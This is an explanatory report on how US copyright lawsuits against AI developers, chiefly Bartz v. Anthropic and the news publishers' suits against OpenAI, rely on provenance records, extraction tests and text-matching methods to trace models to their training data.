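# How Copyright Lawsuits Shape the Tools That Trace AI Models to Their Training Data

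## What a copyright claim must show and what the tools measure

Generative AI models produce text, images or music after training on very large collections of existing work. Much of that work is under copyright, and developers have often used it without a licence. Authors, newspapers, record companies and programmers have sued them, mostly in the United States, and a few of the disputes have ended in settlements or licences. The parties need to know which works went into a model and what happened to them there to win a case or price a licence, so the litigation has created demand for tools that trace a model back to its training data.

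AI safety researchers want similar tools, but to find the training examples that gave a model a dangerous ability or a bad tendency. Evidence good enough for a court may not serve them, partly because "attribution", the usual name for this work, covers several different measurements.

### How training works and where copying can occur

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. To prepare training data, software cleans files such as books, news articles, web pages and code, removes many of the duplicates, and splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Developers repeat this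 over trillions of tokens. A later stage, post-training, gets the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. When a user types a prompt, the model again assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

Copying may occur at four points in this process. The first is when a developer acquires the files, for example by buying and scanning books or by downloading them from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books or papers. The source can matter a great deal under fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence. *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors, Judge Alsup accepted training on books as fair use but refused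 to extend the defence to a general library of pirated books. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

Software makes further copies during training when it cleans the files and feeds them through the model. Defendants tend to concede the copies in the training data and defend them as fair use, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*.

The weights may also hold a copy, though not as a database would. Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, explain that weights store statistical relationships learned from the training data. For some works, these relationships are strong enough that the model could reproduce the text, which researchers call memorisation. Getting a model to output memorised text is called extraction, and it is the only way to observe memorisation from outside the model. Courts paid little attention to the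 model itself until November 2025, when a German court found copies of song lyrics inside one model and an English court found no copies of photographs inside another. US courts had not yet addressed the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

The last point is the output. A user may receive a passage of training text verbatim or nearly so, which is known as regurgitation.

*AI and copyright*, a survey by the law firm Clifford Chance, treats training, the model and outputs separately, though it notes that some courts have let parties argue about all three as a single process. Separating them is better for assessing evidence, because proof of copying at one stage may be very weak evidence of copying at the next.

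### What a plaintiff must prove

A US plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or style. The plaintiff doesn't need to argue resemblance if a developer downloaded a whole book, but a plaintiff suing over an output must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the output resembles the protected expression closely enough to count as taking it.

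Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence shows how a plaintiff can prove copying without an AI tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search engine. It trained its system on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross's own expert stated that the questions corresponding to 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the underlying opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed those headnotes and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of them had been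 copied.

The comparison with the opinions was important here because headnote writers stay close to a court's own language, in which Thomson Reuters has no copyright. A match between memo and headnote would have been weak evidence of copying if both also matched the opinion. Anyone who compares a model's output with a single work faces the same problem, since the words in both may come from a common source.

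Bibas was also willing to judge substantial similarity himself because he considered himself an ordinary user of headnotes, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot. Clifford Chance says it is difficult to link an output to one work among possibly billions, some of which depict or describe the same thing, though the plaintiff's chances improve if the subject appears only once or rarely in the training data. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, the plaintiffs argued, without comparing outputs to their books, that every output of a model trained on those books infringes their copyright, and a California court dismissed that theory. The test for similarity may itself change, since the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court which covers California, has agreed to reconsider its decades-old version, according to Copyhype (2026).

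### How fair use answers the claim

A defendant who copied can still win by proving fair use. The statute lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose rather than repeating the original's. They weigh the factors together, so a defendant can copy entire books and still win.

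As of early December 2026, the law on training remains unsettled. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers on training within two days of each other in June 2025, Alsup in Bartz and Chhabria in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit over the use of books to train Meta's Llama models. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Sidney Stein may rule soon on the same question, which the parties to the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft asked him in September to decide without a trial, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The running list that ChatGPT Is Eating the World has kept since 2024 stood at 90 suits on March 10, and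 the site's map of the litigation, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), showed 139 US suits by August 31. Both totals include settled cases and count merged suits separately. Lemley and Cooper put the number still pending in late August at more than one hundred, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new filings that month.

Meta's victory in Kadrey was narrow. The plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments. On the snippets, he had evidence from Meta's expert, who tried prompts designed to draw out training text and could get no model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. But he thought the plaintiffs might have won by arguing that Meta had copied their books to build a product likely to flood the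 market with similar ones. They barely raised this argument and offered no evidence for it. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would probably be unlawful in most cases.

Lawyers call this theory market dilution, and it divides even the judges who ruled for developers. Alsup compared the authors' worry to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that Authors Alliance, a writers' group, has told Stein's court that the theory contradicts copyright principles and precedent. A tool that traces training data cannot settle the dispute, because dilution depends on whether substitutes reduce sales of the original works. A plaintiff could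 prove all the copying and still have no evidence of market harm, the factor Chhabria considered most important.

Ross lost because its purpose was so close to Westlaw's. In a summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial, Bibas found that purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters and the other two fair use factors favored Ross, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes, and still ruled the use unfair. Montgomery-Reeves agreed with the result because the headnotes were original enough for copyright and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly. Ross's search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions and never generated its own text, but that did not save Ross because the copying that mattered took place before any user typed a question.

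Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's limits almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, sees the ruling as a threat to generative AI defendants in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. On the other side, Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there is hardly any other way to express an idea. The ruling probably matters most to developers whose products substitute for the sources they trained on, and less to those whose models have many unrelated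 uses.

### Four questions behind one word

"Attribution" often means crediting an author. US law covers missing credits under a separate provision, which prohibits removing details such as a work's title or its author's name. Programmers have invoked it against GitHub over its coding assistant, Copilot. That meaning doesn't apply here because a credit is not evidence of origin. A chatbot can name the right author of a passage without having trained on the book.

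What remains is tracing, and there "attribution" blurs four questions. Each calls for a different kind of tool.

| Question | Kind of tool | What a "yes" rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Was the work in the training data? | Provenance record | Documents showing where a file came from, how the developer obtained it and which datasets it entered |
| Do the model's weights hold the work? | Extraction test | Memorised text that a tester gets the model to output |
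| Does this output copy the work? | Similarity search | A close match between the output and the work |
| Did the work influence this output? | Training data attribution | An estimate of how much the work's presence in training changed the output |

A developer's provenance record might show that an engineer downloaded a novel from a shadow library and that the file went into the dataset for the final training run. Together, these facts establish that the novel was in the training data. The download alone would not be enough, because a filter might have removed the file before training. Where no record survives, a plaintiff may fall back on membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in the training data, but this is weaker evidence.

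Now a tester feeds the model the opening lines of chapter nine and asks for the rest. The model writes a plausible account of a ferry strike, but in different words. The tester tries fifty other passages and gets no more than a phrase or two, much as Meta's expert did with the books in Kadrey. The book was in the training data, but the test did not extract it. The weights may still hold the text, because another prompt might work better, and post-training can stop a model from reciting text without necessarily removing it from the weights. Meta had post-trained its models to prevent this kind of output, so the 50-token ceiling describes the models as Meta had modified them. An extraction test is therefore much better at establishing that text is present than that it is absent.

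Suppose the tester gets the model to recite the first page, which the publisher gave away as a sample and hundreds of websites reposted. The weights hold at least that page, but most outputs will have nothing to do with it. When a user asks for a short story about trouble at sea, a similarity search, which looks for shared strings of words or passages close in meaning, finds only stock phrases in common with the book. Bartz involved a similar gap between what a model stores and what it outputs. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the model retained a compressed copy of every book, but Anthropic filtered the model's outputs, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user.

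Another user asks for the novel's first page and gets it almost word for word. This output copies the novel, but the file from the shadow library may have had hardly any influence on it by the strict standard, counterfactual influence, which is how much the output would change if the same model were trained without a given example. The model would have learned the same page from the reposted copies, so the developer could delete the pirated file, train again and see the same output. If the developer removed every copy of the page from the training data, the output would probably look very different. An influence score therefore depends on whether it covers one file or all copies of a work, and a report that doesn't specify which is hard to interpret. The similarity search doesn't have this ambiguity, but it cannot show which copy the words came from or whether the user had pasted the page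 into the prompt.

Influence can also occur without copying. The short story about trouble at sea may owe its plot to the novel without sharing a sentence with it, if few other books in the training data dealt with strikes on ferries. The novelist has no copyright claim over a borrowed idea, but a licence could still provide payment for that influence if the parties agreed on how to measure it. A safety researcher would also care about such influence, because a dangerous tendency need not resemble any sentence in the data that produced it.

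## Bartz v. Anthropic: a settlement based on file records

The authors who sued in Bartz v. Anthropic obtained a $1.5 billion settlement without having to prove what any model had learned from their books. Their case depended on records of which files Anthropic had downloaded and from where.

### From the complaint to the settlement

In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They alleged that Anthropic had pirated their books to build a library and then copied them again to train models.

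The *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic acquired its books. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 Anthropic began buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all of these books in a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and engineers copied selections into "data mixes" for particular models.

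On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but considered the library separately. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. Anthropic argued that the pirated copies also served training, but it had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and Alsup held that training did not justify a permanent, general-purpose collection. A jury would still have had to decide liability and damages, because only Anthropic had asked for a ruling without trial and Alsup therefore had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favour.

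In July he let the case go forward as a class action for the owners of books downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi, whether or not Anthropic had trained on them, according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). US law allows statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss, so the maximum award for seven million works would be about $1 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle rather than risk more than $1 trillion at trial.

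The two sides agreed on terms on August 25, 2025, and Alsup gave preliminary approval a month later. He has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

### How a book qualified

A book first had to be in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) explains that much of the evidence for this came from Anthropic's own files. While the LibGen books were downloading, Mann separately downloaded the library's catalogue, which had a row for each book with its title, author, publisher and MD5 hash, a short string computed from the exact contents of a file. If a file from Anthropic's disks produces the same hash as the one in the catalogue, the file arrived intact.

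However, a matching hash cannot show that the catalogue has the right title, and a few rows described the wrong book. Ben Zhao, the authors' expert, proposed a further check that extracts a file's text, divides it into pieces, hashes each piece and compares the hashes with those from known books.

Anthropic disputed the catalogue's value. One employee swore that the company had not created it and had never relied on it to identify specific LibGen books. Anthropic's expert pointed to ten files, out of five million, that contained no book, but would not estimate whether errors in the catalogue exceeded one percent. Alsup thought such errors were rare enough to sort out before trial. Anthropic then complained in a request to the appeals court that he had certified the class "without any reliable means to identify class members", Law360 reported. The company settled while the request was pending.

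The book also needed an ISBN, the number that identifies a published edition, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Either could lead from the file to a copyright registration. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, which came with less metadata and less complete files. This excluded *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by the plaintiff Johnson, because the only pirated copy in the court's tally came from Books3.

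The third requirement was that the owner had registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Meeting these deadlines allowed every class member to seek statutory damages and to use the registration certificate as evidence of a valid copyright. The requirement excluded authors who had never registered, some of whom objected unsuccessfully.

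The last step was removing duplicates. Anthropic had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd* from the two libraries, but Alsup allowed only one recovery per work. The final Works List includes each copyright registration number once and has 482,460 entries, about 7% of the number of files downloaded.

For the settlement, Anthropic agreed not to contest whether a listed book met these criteria. Claimants then had to prove only that they owned the relevant rights, according to the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

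### What each book earned

Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives $3,109 per work. The deductions appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026):

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Litigation expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | $18,220,000 |
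| Awards to the three class representatives | $45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |

That leaves $2,855 for each listed work. The payment should be somewhat higher, because owners had claimed only 440,490 works by April 16, 2026, and the plan is to redistribute leftover money among class members where practical. If all those claims are valid and the whole remainder goes to them, owners will receive about $3,127 per work, or about $1,560 each for an author and publisher who choose an even split.

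The settlement paid the same amount for every book, whether it was a bestseller or an obscure monograph. Judge Alsup accepted equal awards because Anthropic had pirated all the books in the same way. Payments based on influence would have required estimating how much each book contributed to a model, which nobody had to do under equal awards.

### What the proof left out

The authors did not need to show that Claude had memorised their books or that it had ever reproduced them for a user.

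The Works List identifies books that Anthropic downloaded, not necessarily books it used for training. The fair use order describes models trained on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. Both can be true if the models trained on those portions were never released commercially. Martínez-Olguín quoted Anthropic's statement without making a finding on it. An author who receives a payment therefore cannot tell from it whether the Claude models on the market were trained on the book.

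Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still fighting over it when Alsup ruled on fair use. Someone investigating where a model got a dangerous ability would want that spreadsheet far more than the Works List.

### What the settlement released and left open

Class members gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed works before August 25, 2025, including downloading and training on them. They kept any claims over outputs and later conduct. Owners of books not on the list did not give up any claims.

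Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It did not have to delete or retrain any models. Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or name sources in Claude's outputs, but Martínez-Olguín held that these demands went beyond the settlement.

Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement in time. Some of them have their own cases against Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions separate suits by Chicken Soup for the Soul and Carreyrou, and suggests that the approval order may prompt more suits.

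The settlement also left the law on pirated sources unresolved. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Out of the Shadow Library* that Judge Chhabria, in Kadrey, treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as a step towards training and found the copying fair. Meta still faced a claim that it had distributed books while downloading them. Both companies used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that normally uploads pieces of a file to other users during a download.

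### Which records a developer has reason to keep

Anthropic pirated the novel *The Herd*, then bought and scanned a print copy. The scan was lawful, but the class definition made no exception for books that Anthropic later bought. This kind of liability gives developers a reason to buy books first and keep the receipts, which would have saved about $3,000 on this novel.

Legal risk began to change Anthropic's behaviour before anyone sued. The company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Training without the pirated books caused a "performance hit" in Anthropic's models, so the company looked for purchased books of at least the same quality.

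Good records were also useful for engineering. Anthropic had noticed that training on several copies of one text made a model memorise it and perform worse, so it needed to find duplicates. It also needed to match outputs against known books to block outputs that reproduced them. A safety team could use the same records to find out what a model was trained on.

Bartz also gives a developer that has pirated books a reason to keep worse records, since detailed ones may help authors sue it. The LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues made a class action feasible, while the thinner metadata in Books3 helped Anthropic avoid one over that collection. When Alsup ruled on fair use, he did treat gaps in the evidence as a point against Anthropic, but the authors still had to produce a list of works at class certification. A company that has only bought its books can safely document everything.

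### Can later repairs cure the infringement?

After training, developers can filter a model's outputs or try unlearning, which means altering the finished model to remove the influence of particular training data. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither can erase liability for how a developer obtained and used the data.

Utsunomiya and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a model can be repaired perfectly. For every prompt x and every possible output y, the repaired model's probability P*(y|x) equals the probability in a model retrained without the disputed data, so the data has no counterfactual influence on the outputs. They argue that the developer has still infringed, because infringement is complete when the copying happens, though many engineers would consider the problem solved. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen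 property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft.

Their second argument is that the weights may themselves be an infringing copy, since they are stable files from which someone might recover a work with the right technique. This is convincing against a filter, which leaves the weights unchanged, but less so against the perfect unlearning they assume, because no prompt could then extract more of the work than from a model not trained on it. They would have to show that someone could recover the text from the weights in some other way.

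The larger difficulty is their starting point, that training on copyrighted work without permission infringes. They defend it by arguing that generative models compete with their sources and that developers bypass a market for training licences. US courts have not agreed on this:

| Case | Was the copying fair? | What is left for a repair to cure |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz | Yes for training, no for the pirated library | The piracy, which later filtering would not undo |
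| Kadrey | Yes, even though the books came from shadow libraries | Nothing on the training claim; the distribution claim concerns a separate act |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | No | The copying for training, even though Ross's product never showed users the headnotes |

Ross best supports the argument by Utsunomiya and colleagues, and the appeals court decided it five months after their preprint appeared in April. Bartz supports their argument about the library but contradicts their argument about training.

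An output filter may help a developer show that its use was fair if the filter is in place from the start, though one added after an infringement cannot undo it. Judge Alsup compared Anthropic's output filters to the limits on how much of a book Google Books displays, and added that the plaintiffs would have "a different case" if the outputs had infringed.

The argument is sound if it claims only that fixing a model later does not make unlawful acquisition or training lawful. That supports much of what Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend. They want developers to verify the source of data before training on it and to save regular checkpoints (stored versions of a partly trained model). If a source turns out to be unauthorised, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it and retrain without it. Safety researchers could also use these checkpoints to compare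 a model's behaviour before and after it trained on a suspect dataset.

### Later suits that use the Bartz evidence

The Bartz records soon came up in other disputes. Concord, Universal and several other music publishers were already suing Anthropic when Alsup certified the class. In August 2025 they asked to add a claim over pirated sheet music, saying they had learned of the downloads only from his order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). Baker Botts reports that in January 2026 a group of music publishers filed a new case that included claims over Anthropic's use of shadow libraries.

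Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music followed on August 28, 2026, and they also sued Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) cites Alsup's certification order for the five million LibGen downloads and for Mann's reasons for taking Books3. Music Business Worldwide traces the complaint's figures for both LibGen and PiLiMi to Bartz. The publishers add a list of songs whose lyrics and sheet music, they allege, were in the downloaded books.

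The publishers say the Bartz court "found" piracy, which is a slight overstatement because no jury decided the question. They also concede that they do not yet know everything Anthropic did with the files, and they expect to find out through discovery. They separately allege that Anthropic trained Claude to memorise lyrics and that Claude reproduces them for users. The download records cannot prove either allegation, so the publishers will need training records from Anthropic and tests of Claude.

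## The OpenAI litigation: searching training data and chat logs

The news publishers suing OpenAI had to search the text of its training data, because OpenAI had collected many of their articles as web pages scattered through enormous datasets. Unlike the authors in Bartz, they had no pirate library's catalogue to work from. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they needed records of its conversations with users to prove it.

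Their suits are part of a multidistrict litigation, which handles related federal cases together before trial. According to Hendrix, it began in April 2025, when a dozen cases went to Judge Stein's court in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The news plaintiffs are the New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Together they claim rights in more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

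IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein let key claims go ahead in the same month, partly because the publishers had attached numerous examples of copied outputs to their complaints. The publishers then had to find out what OpenAI had trained on and what outputs real users had received.

### The sandbox

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents on the use of Times articles in training and for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data instead. At a hearing that September, its lawyers said the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. They proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could examine the data on OpenAI's laptops under tight controls, and the court agreed.

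In a joint filing, the publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent ahead and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines.

OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using for storage. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. Even by that account, the experts had to repeat work that they could do in only one room. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI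 would run itself. By the publishers' count, the results arrived nine months after the hearing.

### How text search finds an article

An exact search looks for an identical string of characters. A match is hard to dispute, but the search misses copies with a different style of quotation mark or a stray line of menu text. Searchers therefore often remove punctuation and compare short runs of words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words.

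The sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge" contains eight runs of three consecutive words. If another website's copy has "Monday" instead, an exact search misses it. But only three of the runs include the changed word, so the other five, or 62.5%, still match. A fuzzy search gives each pair of texts a similarity score of this kind and accepts any pair above a threshold.

PPC Land reports the thresholds the publishers use in seeking judgment without a trial. For the Times and the Daily News papers, 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a sequence of 16 words. The experts first remove quoted material, presumably because the newspapers don't own the words of the people they quote. The 16-word requirement makes the test considerably stricter. A copy with every fifteenth word changed keeps 80% of the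 article's three-word sequences but fails because the longest shared sequence is 14 words.

Ziff Davis compares vocabulary. If A is the set of words in the article and B the set in the defendants' file, the usual definitions are:

- containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of the article's words that also appear in the file
- Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of all the words in either text that appear in both

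Ziff Davis calls a pair an exact match if containment reaches 95%, and a revised version if containment reaches 80% and Jaccard similarity is above 50%. Suppose an article has 300 different words, a web page has 500, and they share 270. Containment is 270/300, or 90%, and Jaccard similarity is 270/530, or 51%, so the page just qualifies as a revised version. If readers' comments add 200 new words to the page, Jaccard similarity falls to 37% and the page no longer qualifies, although it still contains the article. Without the Jaccard condition, a very long file could match many articles because it contains most common words. Both scores ignore word order, so two reporters' accounts of one football match may look more alike than they are.

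None of these methods will reliably find a translation or a thorough paraphrase. They also cannot show which copy of an article OpenAI used. The publishers say OpenAI took articles from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and also obtained a corpus of 1.8 million Times articles licensed only for non-commercial use. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the corpus. Settling whether it did requires a provenance record.

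OpenAI says the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in its training data, and argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. Some of those may be absent from the data, and others may be there in a form that fell below a threshold.

### Twenty million conversations

To find out what users had received, the publishers needed output logs, the records of users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

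OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. Its objection (OpenAI, 2025) called the conversations private and told Stein that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims about outputs. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI says it masked personal information in the logs and controls access so that the Times cannot copy or print irrelevant conversations.

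OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first version, which it delivered on December 15, 2025. At a hearing, Wang called the data "unusable" and mentioned 15.4 million logs, which works out to an average of over 1,200 redactions per log. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers complain that this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which they need for their searches.

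In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Project Giraffe and the sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the court about what it could search. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind these allegations.

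The motion concerns an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe. News Plaintiffs allege that its staff built tools to search the training datasets for the publishers' articles, remove personal details from ChatGPT conversations, and run evaluations on those conversations. By June 2023, six months before the Times sued, OpenAI allegedly had 78 million conversations. The publishers say the company had removed personal details from these and from another set of 10 million. The two sets total 88 million, the number in Wang's order. The publishers also say some of the evaluations took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times had written to OpenAI to complain about the use of its articles. If so, the threat of a lawsuit may have prompted some of the research.

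The publishers contrast this with what OpenAI told the court in May 2025. Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified for the company, declared under oath that it had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of logs for specific content and would have to design a custom system for n-gram or fuzzy searches. The publishers say he contradicted this when they questioned him again in April 2026. The court had ordered the second session after finding that OpenAI's objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first.

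OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It called its conduct routine for a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). It had argued earlier that the Giraffe analysis was meant to answer a different question, and that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample. In May 2026 it said those conversations had been available on the publishers' inspection machine for over a year.

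Some of this may be a misunderstanding about scale. A tool that can check a prepared collection of 78 million conversations may be useless on tens of billions of compressed ones, so OpenAI could truthfully have said that it was unable to search everything. Monaco's declaration is harder to defend this way, because 78 million conversations are a large dataset by any ordinary standard.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want the court to treat as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. A jury would have to accept that finding, but the court would be imposing it as a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, so nobody could use it to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news.

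In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions. The July motion was still pending in September, and the publishers were waiting for a ruling on it before requesting judgment on OpenAI's outputs, according to PPC Land.

### What 24 matches in 20 million can show

OpenAI's expert searched the sample of 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about one instance per 833,000 conversations. If the sample were truly random, a count of 24 would be consistent with an expected count of about 15 to 36.

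OpenAI also gives the rates that the publishers' experts found:

| Expert for | Reported rate | Matches this would mean in 20 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

OpenAI presents these rates as agreeing with its own, but they don't all measure the same thing. The last two experts must have searched more than 20 million conversations, because a search of that many could not find 0.4 of a match. The parties' opening expert reports cover 108 million conversations, which is the sample plus the 88 million logs, and identify 68 alleged regurgitations. That is about one in 1.6 million, roughly half of OpenAI's own rate. The publishers' experts may also have searched only for their own clients'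 articles, in which case their rates should be added together before being compared with OpenAI's.

All the figures depend on what counts as a match. The longest verbatim passages in OpenAI's summary were 29 and 43 words long, so a minimum of 50 words would have reduced the count to zero. A lower minimum would add matches, some of them stock phrases or quotations, and a fuzzy search would add replies that change a few words. Counting summaries would add many more, but Stein has already ruled that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the article, though training on the article may well have influenced it. Redactions can lower the count, because news stories are full of personal names and masking them can break up a passage that would otherwise match.

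The denominator also includes unrelated conversations, such as requests for recipes or code. When OpenAI resisted handing over the conversations, it argued that fewer than 0.01% of them related to the publishers' claims. If so, fewer than 2,000 were related, and 24 matches would be at least 1.2% of those. This figure is rough, since a conversation may have counted as related only because its reply resembled an article. Even a rate of one in 833,000 would produce about 12,000 matches in ten billion conversations.

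#### Missing conversations

The publishers say OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations originally drawn for the sample, or 5%, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers count this second group as another 5% of the sample, for a total of over two million conversations, or 10%, but 731,402 is 3.7% of the sample.

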